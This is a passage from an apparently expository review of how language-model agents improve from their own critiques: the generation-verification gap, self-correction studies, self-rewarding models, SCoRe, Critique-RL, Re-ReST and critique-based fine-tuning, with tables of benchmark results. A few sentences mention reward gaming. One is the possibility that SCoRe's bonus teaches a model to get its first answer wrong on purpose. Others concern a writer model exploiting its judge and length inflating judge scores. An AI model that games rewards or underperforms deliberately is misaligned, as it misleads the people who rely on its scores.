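| First round | 54.4 ± 3.6 | 61.9 ± 1.9 | 74.0 ± 3.3 |
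| Second round | 65.9 ± 2.6 | 69.7 ± 1.3 | 76.1 ± 1.3 |

The L model gained 3.7 points in the first round and 2.1 in the second, and its scores varied less from run to run. The total gain has a standard error of about 1.2 points, counting only variation between runs, so the improvement on these particular questions is unlikely to be due to chance.

The base version of PaLM 2-L graded the agent's answers by checking whether each one implied the reference answer. Grading ten runs of every model by hand would have taken too long.

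Aksitov and colleagues checked the automatic grader against earlier human evaluations of a varied set of agents. The Pearson correlation was 0.98, and the Spearman correlation, which compares only the order of the agents, was 0.83. The p-values they report correspond to a sample of about 11 agents. A grader that scored every agent too high by the same amount would still correlate well with human evaluations, so the scores themselves also need to be compared. For the four models with both kinds of score on Bamboogle, the mean automatic score is within two points of the human score, and the order is the same.

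This is good evidence that the grader can compare agents on Bamboogle, but it isn't evidence about the ranker. The ranker had a much harder task because it had to pick the best next step without knowing the correct answer or what the step would lead to. The grader only had to compare an answer with a correct one it was given.

Besides using Bamboogle as a final test, Aksitov and colleagues used it to choose the sampling temperature, when to stop training each model, and whether to run another round. They did not train on its questions or tune the prompts on them. But choosing settings by their score on a test tends to inflate that score a little, and they recognised the danger of overfitting.

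### A second test, graded by people

To guard against this, they wrote BamTwoogle, a set of 100 questions kept for final measurements. It is slightly harder than Bamboogle. Changes in Google's search had made some Bamboogle questions answerable with a single search, so every BamTwoogle question requires at least two steps, and some require three or four. The writers checked by hand that the answers did not appear on the first page of Google results, and they avoided answers that were ambiguous or likely to change. Google Research lists the set among its public datasets.

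People graded one run of each second-round model and one run of the original prompted model on both question sets. On Bamboogle, the prompted L model got 86 of 125 questions right (68.8%) and the second-round L model got 93 (74.4%). On BamTwoogle, the prompted model got 68 of 100 right and the second-round model got 74.

A gain of seven questions in a single run is small. If human-graded scores vary between runs as much as the automatic scores do, the difference between single runs of these two models has a standard deviation of about 3.7 points, and the observed gain of 5.6 points is only one and a half times that. Aksitov and colleagues maintain that both sets are large enough to detect the effects they were studying. This is reasonable for the Bamboogle averages over ten runs, at least with regard to noise between runs, but the human-graded comparison is much weaker.

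Repeating the test does not reduce the other source of uncertainty, the choice of questions. An ordinary 95% error bar around the score of 74.4% extends about 7.7 points either way. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) that such error bars are usually too narrow for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. The comparison between two models is somewhat more precise than the error bar suggests, because both answered the same questions and an unusually easy set would have raised both scores.

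The L model improved by about the same amount on both tests, including BamTwoogle, which was not used to choose the settings. This is the best argument that the gain is real. The model probably did get better at answering such questions, by about six points, but these data are not enough to estimate the gain precisely.

### How close the smallest model came

Aksitov and colleagues state in their abstract that a fine-tuned small model performs comparably with the prompted large one while having "two orders of magnitude fewer parameters". The human grades on Bamboogle support this. The prompted L model got 86 questions right, the S model got 85 and the XS model got 84. On BamTwoogle, the L model got 68 right, while the S and XS models each got 63.

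A difference of five questions out of 100 is again within the range of chance, so these results don't establish whether the small model is worse or equally good. Its performance seems close, but it may be modestly worse, and the wider gap is on the set that wasn't used to choose the settings.

The comparison is also with the large model before any fine-tuning. The trajectories in the second batch came from the L model after its first round of fine-tuning, when it scored 74.0 on the automatic test, eight points above the XS model trained on them. The second-round L model beat the XS model by nine questions on Bamboogle and 11 on BamTwoogle. The XS model also sampled 16 candidates per step, compared with four for the larger models, which offsets some of the computation saved by using a smaller model. Even so, the XS model could not reliably follow the prompts before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning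 turned it into a working search agent.

### Better data, more data and filtering by hand

Fine-tuning larger models takes much more compute, so Aksitov and colleagues ran most of their comparisons of training data on the XS model. The "pilot" was an earlier, simpler batch of 500 trajectories, with questions only from HotpotQA and one of the Reddit sets. They trained on the lowest-perplexity steps from this batch and did not use the ranker.

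| Data used to train XS | Trajectories | Training examples | Bamboogle score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, filtered by hand | 500 | 3,015 | 44.7 |
| Pilot, unfiltered | 500 | 4,518 | 47.2 |
| First round | 2,000 | 17,970 | 54.4 |
| Second round, one attempt per question | 2,000 | 18,007 | 63.4 |
| Second round, two attempts | 4,000 | 36,238 | 65.6 |
| Second round, four attempts | 8,000 | 72,424 | 65.9 |

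At this scale, a better source of data helped much more than a larger quantity. The clearest result is the nine-point rise from the first round to a second-round batch that used the same questions and nearly the same number of examples, but took its trajectories from the fine-tuned L model. Doubling the number of attempts then added 2.2 points, and doubling it again added 0.3.

Oddly, the student gained much more than the teacher. Between the two batches, the L model that produced the trajectories improved by only 3.7 points on Bamboogle, but the XS model trained on them improved by nine. One possible explanation is that the fine-tuned L model wrote in a more regular format, which a small model could copy more easily. Some of the apparent improvement in the data would then be in format rather than content, but the experiments do not test this.

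Aksitov and colleagues read through the pilot examples by hand and removed about a third of them for faults such as unhelpful queries, empty thoughts and summaries that left out something important. Surprisingly, the XS model did 2.5 points worse when trained on the filtered set than on the unfiltered one. They suggest that the smaller set gave the model less practice with the prompt format. They also note that a removed step still appeared among the past actions in later examples from the same trajectory.

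The drop is less than twice its standard error, again counting only noise between runs, so it is safer to conclude that the filtering didn't help than that it did harm. The drop also doesn't show that human judgement of steps is useless. A fairer test would have compared the filtered set with a random selection of 3,015 examples, or thrown out the rest of a trajectory after a bad step. However, the second explanation also applies to the ranker, since it replaced single steps and left the history that followed unchanged.

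### What the self-checks added

The agent writes a draft before it checks its work, so Aksitov and colleagues could measure the effect of the checks by grading both the drafts and the final answers. The prompted L model's final answers scored 0.8 points higher than its drafts. This gain was 0.9 points after the first round of fine-tuning and 1.1 points after the second. For the second-round S and XS models, the gains were 0.5 and 0.3 points. The checks lowered the first-round XS model's score by 0.4 points.

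The checks helped the large model slightly and the smallest very little. The L model's gain from checking barely changed over the two rounds, even though the whole agent improved by nearly six points and its training examples included the checking steps. Aksitov and colleagues conclude that self-improvement did not seem to affect the benefit of self-critique, and they ask what changes to the method would make it have an effect.

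The self-checks are separate from the ranker. Removing them would affect the agent's answers when it is used, while removing the ranker would change the training data.

### No experiment isolates the ranker

Aksitov and colleagues emphasise that their agent improved "purely from stepwise AI feedback", without human-labelled training data. Yet none of their comparisons isolates what this feedback contributed. The closest is between the unfiltered pilot and the first round, where the XS model rose from 47.2 to 54.4. The first round added the ranker, but it also had four times as many trajectories and two more sources of questions. Any of these changes could account for the seven-point gain. Both self-improvement rounds used the ranker, so comparing them does not show its effect either.

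A simple experiment is missing, which would use the 2,000 first-round trajectories to fine-tune one model on the steps the ranker chose and another on the steps with the lowest perplexity. If the second model did just as well, the gains would have come from training a model on its own most predictable outputs, and the ranker's judgement would have added nothing. The published results are equally compatible with this explanation and with the ranker's judgement producing most of the gains.

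The hand-filtered pilot improved the L model from 70.3 to 71.5 without any ranking. This is weak evidence that fine-tuning alone produces some gain, because the difference is about the size of its standard error.

### Beyond the second round

Aksitov and colleagues presented the work at a workshop of the 2024 ICLR machine-learning conference and acknowledged its limits. They wrote the prompts by hand, used small tests and few models, and gave the agent only one tool. They also stopped after two rounds and left open how many more would bring a worthwhile gain. It is also unclear whether small models would always score below the original prompted model, as the S and XS models still did on both human-graded tests.

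The L model gained 3.7 points and then 2.1, which may reflect diminishing returns, but two gains are too few to establish a trend. The second round also used four times as many trajectories, and Aksitov and colleagues tested the effect of quantity only on the XS model. Reusing the same 2,000 questions may also limit further progress.

Later developers have tried having a model write new questions for the agent, but these are evidently not always harder. In *Dr. Free*, Qian, Liang and colleagues (2026) examined reproductions of one such system, Dr. Zero. They found that more than 80% of the questions meant to need several steps had been written without any searches, and that for most of these the answer was already in the passage the model started from.

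Search agents have now been trained in longer runs, though with other models and training methods. In *Search-E1* (Liang, Ma and Chen, 2026), each round consists of GRPO followed by self-distillation from the agent's own successful searches. Over three rounds, a 3-billion-parameter model's average score on seven question sets rose from 41.5% after the first GRPO stage to 44.0%, with smaller gains towards the end. But Liang and colleagues used reference answers to decide which searches had succeeded, so their results do not show how long an agent can keep improving from its own judgement.

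In *Self-Evolving Agents through Privileged Retrospective Distillation*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained agents for ten rounds without using correct answers or rewards from a checker to update the model. The teacher is the same model, given notes on past attempts and shown how the current attempt turned out. On simulated household tasks, an 8-billion-parameter model improved from 62.9% to 76.6%. On search questions, it went from 35.4% to 37.9%, and scores stayed nearly flat across the rounds. A 14-billion-parameter model reached 38.7% from the same starting point.

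Self-judgement may not be why the models failed to improve themselves on search. GRPO, which had the correct answers, reached only 37.3% with either model in the same comparison. The notes themselves were still useful. When Zhou and colleagues gave them to the untrained 14-billion-parameter model while it answered, it scored 41.4%, more than it did after ten rounds of training on them.

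## Can a model judge its own work well enough to learn from the verdicts?

A model can learn from its own verdicts if it accepts its good outputs more often than its bad ones. Many models meet this condition in school mathematics. But a model that meets it on average can still accept wrong answers more often than right ones on particular questions, and training makes it worse on those questions.

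### When checking is easier than producing

For some tasks, checking an answer is much easier than producing one. A developer can run a program against test cases in seconds, however long it took to write, and a reader can follow a step of a proof without knowing how anyone thought of it. Facts are different because a model seems to need the same knowledge to judge from memory whether a golden eagle can reach 320 km/h as it does to state the bird's top speed.

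*Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) makes this idea measurable. Let $J(\pi)$ be the average quality of a model's outputs, such as the share that are correct. For a judge $v$ that keeps some outputs and discards the rest, let $\pi_v$ be the model's distribution over the kept outputs, as in ReST-EM's expectation step but with the judge's verdicts in place of the known answers. The generation-verification gap is the improvement from filtering, $J(\pi_v) - J(\pi)$. When a model judges itself, the gap equals the gain from one round of filtered self-training, provided the new model matches $\pi_v$ exactly. The gap is negative if the kept outputs are worse on average than the model's outputs overall.

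To measure the gap, Song and colleagues had pretrained models write 128 answers to each question and judge every answer once. On GSM8K, a set of about 1,300 school mathematics problems, the smallest models had a gap of zero or less with nearly every way of asking for a verdict, although they solved some of the problems. Medium and large models had a positive gap whenever they reasoned before giving the verdict. When different models wrote and judged the answers, a stronger judge widened the gap, while a stronger writer narrowed it because the stronger writer's remaining mistakes were harder to spot.

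On 4-by-4 sudoku puzzles, only models of about 70 billion parameters benefited from filtering answers by their own verdicts. Filtering raised Qwen-2 72B's score from 8.8% to 25.8%, but the 7-billion-parameter version solved 2.1% of the puzzles and filtering did not improve its score. This is surprising because solving a large sudoku grid can take enormous computation, while checking a finished one takes very little. Song and colleagues suggest that checking a grid still takes some reasoning, and that the models had probably seen plenty of checked mathematics in pretraining but little checked sudoku.

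On 3,610 trivia questions, filtering changed accuracy by less than one percentage point at every model size. Song and colleagues concluded that facts are about as hard to verify as to recall.

In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) found an apparently opposite result when they fine-tuned eight open models on sentences stating invented facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease. The models learned to recognise a correct statement before they could produce the fact. Later training on unrelated text damaged recall more than recognition. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 models showed the same pattern on real stock prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers, depending on how much had been written about them.

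The two results are compatible because Davidson and colleagues mainly supplied the candidate answers themselves, with equal weight on right and wrong ones, whereas in self-training the model generates the candidates. If the model would recognise a fact but almost never states it, the filter has almost no correct answers to keep. A search engine can supply the right candidate, so a search agent may be able to use this gap between recognising and stating facts when a chatbot working from memory cannot.

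Davidson and colleagues also found that when they trained a model on a new answer to an old question, it began giving the new answer but still judged both to be correct. This is a problem when facts change, because a filter that relies on the model's judgments can't tell the current answer from the outdated one.

### The odds of a correct answer

A short calculation shows how good a judge has to be. Suppose a share $p$ of the outputs for a question is correct, and the judge keeps correct outputs at rate $t$ and wrong ones at rate $f$. The kept set then contains correct and wrong outputs in the proportion $pt$ to $(1-p)f$. If the next model reproduces the kept set, its accuracy $p'$ satisfies

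$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{t}{f}$$

Each round therefore multiplies the odds of a correct answer by $t/f$. Accuracy rises if $t$ is larger than $f$, even slightly, and falls if $t$ is smaller.

Suppose a model starts at 40% correct, which is odds of 2 to 3. A judge with $t = 0.9$ and $f = 0.3$ triples the odds each time, to 2 to 1 and then 6 to 1. Now suppose the model makes a confident mistake on a fifth of the questions. When it judges its answers to those questions, it prefers the mistake to the correct answer, with $t = 0.5$ and $f = 0.8$.

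| | Before training | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the four fifths judged well | 40% | 67% | 86% |
| Accuracy on the fifth judged badly | 40% | 29% | 21% |
| Accuracy on all questions | 40% | 59% | 73% |
| Outputs the judge accepts on the fifth judged badly | 68% | 71% | 74% |

The overall score rises by 33 points while accuracy on a fifth of the questions nearly halves. The judge's acceptance rate also rises on those questions, so it doesn't reveal the decline. Developers would notice only if they tested those questions separately against answers from outside the training loop.

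The formula simplifies a good deal. It assumes that $t$ and $f$ stay fixed, but when a model judges itself, training also changes the judge. It treats each question separately, but a real model may apply what it learns on one question to others. It also weights all questions equally in the average, but a plain filter would take more training examples from the badly judged questions, since the judge accepts 68% of outputs there and 54% elsewhere.

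Training also does not always reproduce the kept data. Song and colleagues found that two of their models improved more in the first round than filtering could explain, because fine-tuning had also taught them to put the answer in the expected format.

The example also overstates the gains, with 27 points added on the well-judged questions in the first round. In one comparison by Song and colleagues, filtering Qwen-2 72B's answers by a single method of judgement added at most 2.5 points, and keeping only answers that passed all three methods added 3.7. When they repeated the whole cycle on GSM8K with other Qwen models, the gap shrank almost to zero within two or three rounds. They suspect the models had settled on wrong answers to some questions, as in the badly judged fifth of the example.

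### Correcting an answer takes a better judge than filtering

Many tests of self-judgement ask the model to correct its answer, which is harder than sorting answers for a training set. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked models to answer a question, review the answer and then answer again. GPT-4 initially scored 95.5% on a sample of 200 GSM8K questions. Its score rose to 97.5% when the researchers used the answer key to stop the process at the first correct answer, but without the key it fell to 91.5% after one review and 89.0% after two.

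GPT-3.5's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about common sense fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after it reviewed its answers once. Accuracy rose to 89.7% when it revised only the answers that an answer key marked wrong. That gain is not good evidence of self-correction, since guessing at random until the key marked an answer right would also raise the score.

The wording of the request also affected accuracy. GPT-4 Turbo started at 91.5% on GSM8K and fell to 88.0% after one review when asked to report any serious problems, but only to 91.0% when asked to verify the answer and explain. None of the prompts Huang and colleagues tried improved accuracy.

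Huang and colleagues also cast doubt on part of the success of Self-Refine, in which a model revises its own drafts. One of its tasks was to write a text that used every word on a list. With the original prompts, revision raised the score from 44% to 67%. When Huang and colleagues stated the requirements more clearly in the first request, the first draft scored 81.8%, and revising it lowered the score to 75.1%.

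Having several copies of a model debate was no better. GPT-3.5 scored 83.0% on GSM8K after two rounds of debate, which used nine responses in all, and 88.2% when its answer was the most common of nine independent responses.

The models in these tests date from 2023, so their scores are a poor guide to what systems can do in 2026, but the reason for the losses is less dated. When most first answers are right, even a judge that rarely flags a right answer can flag more right answers than wrong ones. GPT-4 initially got 191 of 200 answers right. If a judge wrongly flagged 5% of the right answers and caught half of the nine wrong ones, it would flag about ten right answers and four or five wrong ones. A model that rewrote every flagged answer would then put about ten right answers at risk to fix five at most.

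A developer who used the same verdicts as a filter would lose ten good training examples, but the kept set would be 97.6% correct instead of 95.5%. So a judge that does harm when a model revises its answers can still be good enough to select training data. Huang and colleagues showed that models of the time could not reliably correct themselves, but those models might still have learned from their own verdicts. The search agent, whose self-checks added about a point to the large model's score, could also compare its draft with text from the web, which these tests did not allow.

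### Models overrate their own outputs

A judge may also favour its own work. *Pride and Prejudice* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) defines self-bias as the average difference between the score a model gives its own outputs and their true score. In its experiment, six models translated from languages such as Yoruba and Igbo and scored their translations on a scale from −25 to 0, where 0 is perfect. Each model then revised its translation up to ten times, accepting a revision only if its own score went up.

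One graduate student scored 50 of the Yoruba translations before and after revision for three of the models. GPT-4 overrated its first translations by 8.1 points and its tenth revisions by 14.6. Gemini's overrating rose from 9.6 points to 17.6. The student found no measurable improvement in the translations, though an automatic measure suggested they had become more fluent.

In one example, the Yoruba sentence was about mice that were no longer diabetic. GPT-4's translation described four rats that had developed diabetes, and both GPT-4 and the human rater scored it −11. After two revisions, the translation still described diabetic rats. The human rater again gave it −11, but GPT-4 gave it 0, a perfect score.

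Overrating doesn't necessarily spoil a training set. If a judge adds eight points to every candidate, the ranking stays the same. Overrating does harm when the extra points go mostly to certain mistakes, which makes $f$ larger than $t$ for those questions. Very generous scoring can also make a threshold useless, because a filter can't separate outputs that all have full marks. When Song and colleagues asked models to score their own answers out of 10, the most common score was 10.

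Xu and colleagues also measured what happens when a model picks the best of several samples, as in a training loop. LLaMA-2 7B overrated its translation by 8.8 points with one sample and by 20.9 points when it chose from 32. Some of this increase would occur with any imperfect judge, even one with no preference for its own work, because the highest of 32 noisy scores is likely to be one that noise raised. The measurement therefore doesn't show how much of the increase comes from self-preference. Either way, sampling more candidates gives the judge's mistakes more influence over which one is chosen.

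Xu and colleagues ran a better test of self-preference, using translations from a separate system. GPT-4 and Gemini at first scored these translations too harshly. Each model then paraphrased them in its own style, without trying to improve them. The paraphrases were worse translations, but the models rated them as improvements.

Accurate critiques from outside did help. Xu and colleagues gave three models error reports from a scorer that had access to a correct human translation. The reports gave the place, type and severity of each error but no correction, and all three models' translations steadily improved. So the models could fix many of their errors once something else had found them.

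### A model that sets its own rewards

Those experiments did not include training on the scores. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 70B on its own judgements of its responses. In each round, the model wrote four responses to each new prompt and gave each response three scores out of five. For each prompt, the researchers paired the responses with the highest and lowest average scores, then trained the model on these pairs using direct preference optimisation.

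They report that the model got better at judging responses as well as writing them. The results below show how often it agreed with people about which of two responses was better.

| Training so far | Agreement with human rankings |
|---|---|
| Human-written responses only | 65.1% |
| Plus examples of judging, filtered by human rankings | 78.7% |
| Plus one round on its own verdicts | 80.4% |
| Plus a second round | 81.7% |

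Most of this improvement came from human ratings. To make the judging examples, Yuan and colleagues had a model write assessments and kept 1,630 whose scores ranked the responses as human raters had. Training on these examples added 13.6 points, and the two rounds of self-training added another three. The self-training data contained hardly any examples of judging, so Yuan and colleagues suggest that the model judged better because it had improved at following instructions in general. But they measured the three-point gain on only 541 examples, so some of it may be chance.

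When GPT-4 judged the model's responses against GPT-4 Turbo's, the model's win rate rose from 9.9% to 20.4% over the course of training. Its responses also became more than twice as long, and raters of all kinds tend to favour length, as Yuan and colleagues acknowledge. In a blind comparison on 50 prompts, the researchers also preferred the later versions by a growing margin, so a quirk of GPT-4 can't fully explain the improvement, though length might.

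But the model's score on GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, fell from 60.3% to 57.7% over the two rounds of self-training. Yuan and colleagues think this is partly because few of the prompts called for reasoning. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) also describes existing self-rewarding methods as poor at mathematics.

Yuan and colleagues also tried adding just the best responses to the training set, much as ReST does, but the model improved only when trained on pairs of better and worse responses. They stopped after two rounds of self-training and expected the improvement to level off eventually.

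A follow-up called Meta-Rewarding is meant to delay this by having the model judge its own judgements and train on those as well. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, its developers wanted to avoid a judge that stops improving while the writer learns to exploit it. But the same model makes both judgements, so a misconception that distorts the first could easily distort the second.

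### Training the judge with an answer key

Judging improves with training, at least when a program can check the answers. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) had Gemini 1.5 Flash answer each MATH problem, read an instruction that there might be an error, and answer again. Before training, the model got 52.6% right on the first attempt and 41.4% on the second.

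Kumar and colleagues found that filtered imitation barely helped. They first fine-tuned the model only on cases in which it had turned a wrong answer into a right one, as in STaR. Its second attempt was still 14.2 points worse than its first, since none of the examples showed it leaving a right answer alone. Adding such examples made the second attempt better than the first, but only by 0.4 points. Another version, trained on wrong answers paired with right ones, learned to fix the recorded mistakes but got worse at fixing the mistakes it made after training.

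Their own method, SCoRe, uses online reinforcement learning in two stages. The first stage rewards a correct second attempt and penalises the model for changing how it writes the first. The second stage rewards both attempts and adds a bonus to the reward for the second,

$$\alpha\,(r_2 - r_1)$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for a wrong one. If $\alpha$ is 2, fixing a mistake earns two extra points, spoiling a right answer costs two, and leaving the result as it was earns nothing. Without the bonus, a model can do just as well on the training problems by giving its best answer first and never changing it, which is what ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to do.

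Kumar and colleagues recommend an $\alpha$ above 1 for the bonus. The total reward as they write it is then higher for correcting a wrong answer than for giving two right ones, so a model could in principle learn to get the first answer wrong on purpose. This evidently didn't happen on MATH, where first-attempt accuracy rose to 60.0% and second-attempt accuracy reached 64.4%.

The 15.6% improvement in self-correction reported in the abstract is the difference between the trained model's gain of 4.4 points from its first attempt to its second and the untrained model's loss of 11.2 points. Nearly all of the improvement came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones. The untrained model did this on 15.8% of problems and the trained model on 1.4%. The share of problems on which the model corrected a wrong answer rose only from 4.6% to 5.8%. A model trained for a single attempt got 61.8%,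 about 2.6 points less than the self-correcting model got on its second attempt. On programming problems, the second attempt added more, 12.2 points.

*Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trains a critic to comment on another model's answers. Both start from the same base model, and the answering model stays fixed. One way to train the critic is to reward it when the revised answer is correct. *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) introduces *CTRL*, which uses a similar reward for programming and checks the revised code by running it. But when Xi and colleagues tried rewards of this kind, some critics became too cautious to correct mistakes, while others also pushed for changes to right answers. Each critic got better at recognising either right or wrong answers and worse at recognising the other kind.

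Critique-RL first rewards the critic only for its verdict, giving it one point if it correctly says whether the answer is right. The second stage rewards a correct revision, adds 0.2 for a correct verdict, and penalises the critic for moving far from the model produced by the first stage.

With a 3-billion-parameter model on MATH, accuracy was 36.9% without a critic, 44.2% with a critic that had only been fine-tuned on examples, and 48.6% with Critique-RL. The fine-tuned critic's verdicts were right 66.5% of the time, only slightly above the 63.1% it would have scored by calling every answer wrong. The full Critique-RL method raised the critic's accuracy to 82.8%. If the critic's errors fell evenly on right and wrong answers, $t/f$ would have risen from about 2 to nearly 5, making the critic a much better filter.

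Xi and colleagues say their method works without stronger supervision, meaning that no stronger model writes the critiques. Both stages of the method still check answers against a key, and SCoRe also depends on answer keys or test cases. Neither method needs them after training, so people do the work of preparing the training problems, and the model can then judge new ones alone.

How far the skill carries over to other problems is less certain. With a Critique-RL critic, a 7-billion-parameter model improved from 80.3% to 89.7% on another set of mathematics problems and from 19.4% to 21.4% on a harder one. A search agent's judge has to choose between queries, which have no answer key. Developers could reward the judge when the search ends in a correct answer, but they would again need questions with known answers, and a bad summary can still lead to a wrong answer after a good query.

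## How do later agents turn critiques into training data?

Aksitov and colleagues used critiques only to choose among steps that their search agent had already written. Later methods make more use of the critique's content. Some developers have a model rewrite a failed attempt and train the agent on the new version, while others train the agent to write the critique. Many methods from 2026 give the feedback to a copy of the model and train the original to match the copy's predictions.

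### How little a filter can leave

Developers wanted more than a filter because filtering can leave few attempts to train on, as an early experiment in self-improvement on the web shows. In *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve at Web Agent Tasks*, Patel, Hofmarcher and colleagues (2024) had an open model with 72 billion parameters attempt each of the 812 tasks in WebArena, a set of realistic websites for testing agents. They were left with 58 attempts after discarding those in which the model wrote that the task was impossible, gave an empty or "not applicable" answer, or caused an error.

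About 43% of the attempts the filter kept had completed the task, compared with 7% of all attempts. In terms of the formula in the last section, the filter multiplied the odds of success by about ten. But it threw out more than half of the successful attempts. Some of these were probably at tasks that an agent can pass by stopping at once and answering "not applicable", which the filter treated as giving up.

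Patel and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on steps from the 58 attempts, on tasks and solutions that the model had invented, or on both. The best mixture raised the completion rate by 31%, evidently a relative gain from 7% to a little over 9%. The training attempts came from the same tasks as the test. The critique did little more than detect when the agent had given up, and the agent learned nothing from the discarded attempts.

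### Repairing failed attempts

*Re-ReST* (Dou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) adds a second model, called the reflector, to make use of failed attempts. The reflector starts from the same base model as the agent but has its own weights.

The agent makes three attempts at each training task, and an external check scores them. The check runs unit tests for programming, compares the answer with the known one for questions, and reports success or failure for household tasks. Successful attempts go straight into the training set. The reflector receives each failed attempt with the check's output and writes a corrected version, which joins the training set only if it passes the same check.

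Each of the agent's training examples contains only the task and a successful attempt. Dou and colleagues leave out the failed attempt, the feedback and any reasoning about what went wrong. They also discard every correction that failed the second check.

The reflector is also trained before it is used. When the agent succeeds on one attempt at a task and fails on another, the reflector is trained on the pair to turn the failed attempt into the successful one. On HotpotQA, the agent alone found a correct answer to 37% of the training questions. An untrained reflector raised this to 44% and a trained one to 51%.

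| Test and model | Untrained agent (%) | Trained on its own successes (%) | Trained on successes and repairs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Llama-2 13B | 20.0 | 27.6 | 29.6 |
| HotpotQA, Llama-3 8B | 30.0 | 34.4 | 36.8 |
| Household tasks, Llama-2 7B | 8.9 | 37.3 | 51.4 |
| Python programming, CodeLlama 13B | 48.6 | 54.5 | 56.4 |

Repairs helped most on the household tasks, where the agent rarely succeeded on its own. They raised the success rate of the training samples there from 11% to 48%. In programming the rate was already 67%, so there were fewer failures to repair. The HotpotQA gains could be partly chance, since two points on a 500-question test is only ten questions. But sampling up to six attempts per question without a reflector solved fewer training questions and didn't produce a better agent.

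The reflector's benefit depended largely on an outside check. Dou and colleagues also tried it on test questions, where the agent would not normally know whether its answer was right. They had the reflector revise three answers without that knowledge, then took the most common answer among the three originals and three revisions. This scored 32.0%, compared with 30.8% for the most common of six ordinary answers. When correct answers guided the revisions, the score was 36.8%.

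Because Re-ReST deletes the failed attempt, the agent gets no practice in recovering from a mistake. *Agent-R* (2025) keeps part of it. According to *Beyond Corrected Actions* (Zeng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), the method explores a tree of possible attempts, then joins the start of a failed branch, up to and including the first mistaken step, to a successful branch. The agent's own model picks that step, and the outcomes of the branches provide the outside evidence. In the bird example, the agent would search for a ranking by level flight, then turn to a ranking by top speed.

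### Learning to explain the mistake

Zeng and colleagues train the agent on the text of the critique itself. In their method, critique-augmented agentic fine-tuning (CAFT), the agent attempts each training task 16 times. An expert model, Gemma 4 31B, then marks every step right or wrong and, for each wrong step, writes a critique and the action the agent should have taken.

Suppose a customer-service agent cancels a flight without checking whether the airline's rules allow it. CAFT leaves the cancellation in the record, adds a fixed message saying that the last action was wrong, and trains the agent to reply with the critique, followed by the right action. Training on corrected actions would instead delete the cancellation and teach the agent to look up the rules at that point. CAFT also keeps correct steps in the training set, at a tenth of the weight.

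Nobody sends the agent such a message once it is in use, so the method helps only if practice in explaining mistakes leads the agent to make fewer of them.

Zeng and colleagues tested this on 60 customer-service tasks for an airline and a shop, with a simulated customer, and on 100 requests in WebShop, a simulated online store. None of these tasks was in the training set. The table shows the percentage of tasks each agent completed.

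| Test and agent | Before training | Corrected actions | Critiques only | Critiques and corrected actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service, Gemma 4 E2B | 24.5 | 35.9 | 42.6 | 46.6 |
| Customer service, Gemma 4 E4B | 42.4 | 49.7 | 53.2 | 52.1 |
| Customer service, Gemma 4 31B | 65.1 | 66.7 | 69.4 | 69.4 |
| Customer service, Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | 47.8 | 52.1 | 59.3 | 60.3 |
| WebShop, Gemma 4 E2B | 43.1 | 54.6 | 60.3 | 65.3 |
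| WebShop, Gemma 4 E4B | 42.1 | 59.2 | 59.5 | 62.6 |
| WebShop, Gemma 4 31B | 53.1 | 59.6 | 60.4 | 61.0 |
| WebShop, Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | 24.3 | 31.6 | 54.8 | 58.9 |

The full method beat training on corrected actions in all eight comparisons, by an average of 8.4 percentage points. Much of that gain comes from Nemotron on WebShop, and without that comparison the average is 5.6 points.

Training on critiques alone also beat training on corrected actions every time, by an average of 6.3 points, even though these agents never trained on the right action for a step marked wrong. Keeping the mistake in the record accounts for little of this gain, since agents that saw the mistake but trained only on the correction did just 1.3 points better than agents that never saw it. However, a critique can imply the right action. An agent that learns to write "you cancelled before checking the rules" has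 more or less learned to check the rules first. The experiment shows that the critique text helps, but it can't separate the value of explaining a mistake from the value of indicating what to do instead.

Imitating the expert's own successful trajectories was less reliable. On customer service it did slightly better than CAFT for the two small Gemma agents and worse for Nemotron. On WebShop all three small agents scored below 20%, lower than before training, because they kept searching and never bought anything.

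Gemma 4 31B was both agent and critic in two of the eight comparisons, and it improved by 4.3 points on customer service and 7.9 on WebShop. But Zeng and colleagues gave the critic information that the agent did not have, including the reference actions and the grading criteria. When they withheld this information, the three smaller agents lost an average of 7.5 points on customer service, and the two smallest Gemma agents did worse than they had with corrected actions from a fully informed expert. Zeng and colleagues did not run this test with Gemma 4 31B as its own critic, so its gains are evidence for self-critique with access to the answers, but little evidence about unaided self-critique. After a second round, its customer-service score fell back to 65.4%, about where it had started.

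### Training on explanations alone

A simpler method uses neither the expert nor the corrected actions. Light, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Shockingly Simple Self-Retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL*, had an agent attempt a software repair and then write several explanations of how the attempt had gone. They fine-tuned the agent only on the words of the explanations. The actions and observations stayed in the context, but the agent wasn't trained to reproduce them. The training data included explanations of both successful and failed attempts, and nobody filtered them for accuracy.

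A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 44.2% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, before training and 49.2% after 20 updates. The same model trained with GRPO solved 48.0% after 40 updates and 46.0% after 90. The 1.2-point lead over GRPO's 48.0% is six problems, which is too few to show that training on the explanations works better than training on rewards.

The saving in time is clearer. The explanation-trained model reached 49.0% in 1.3 hours, while GRPO took 8.3 hours to reach 48.0%. With a 9-billion-parameter model, explanation training reached 58.8% in 1.9 hours, while GRPO reached 55.8% in 5.3 hours. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder set, the 4-billion-parameter model started at 23.9%, and GRPO raised its score to 25.3%. Explanation training raised it further, to 26.8% according to the abstract or 29.0% according to the results section.

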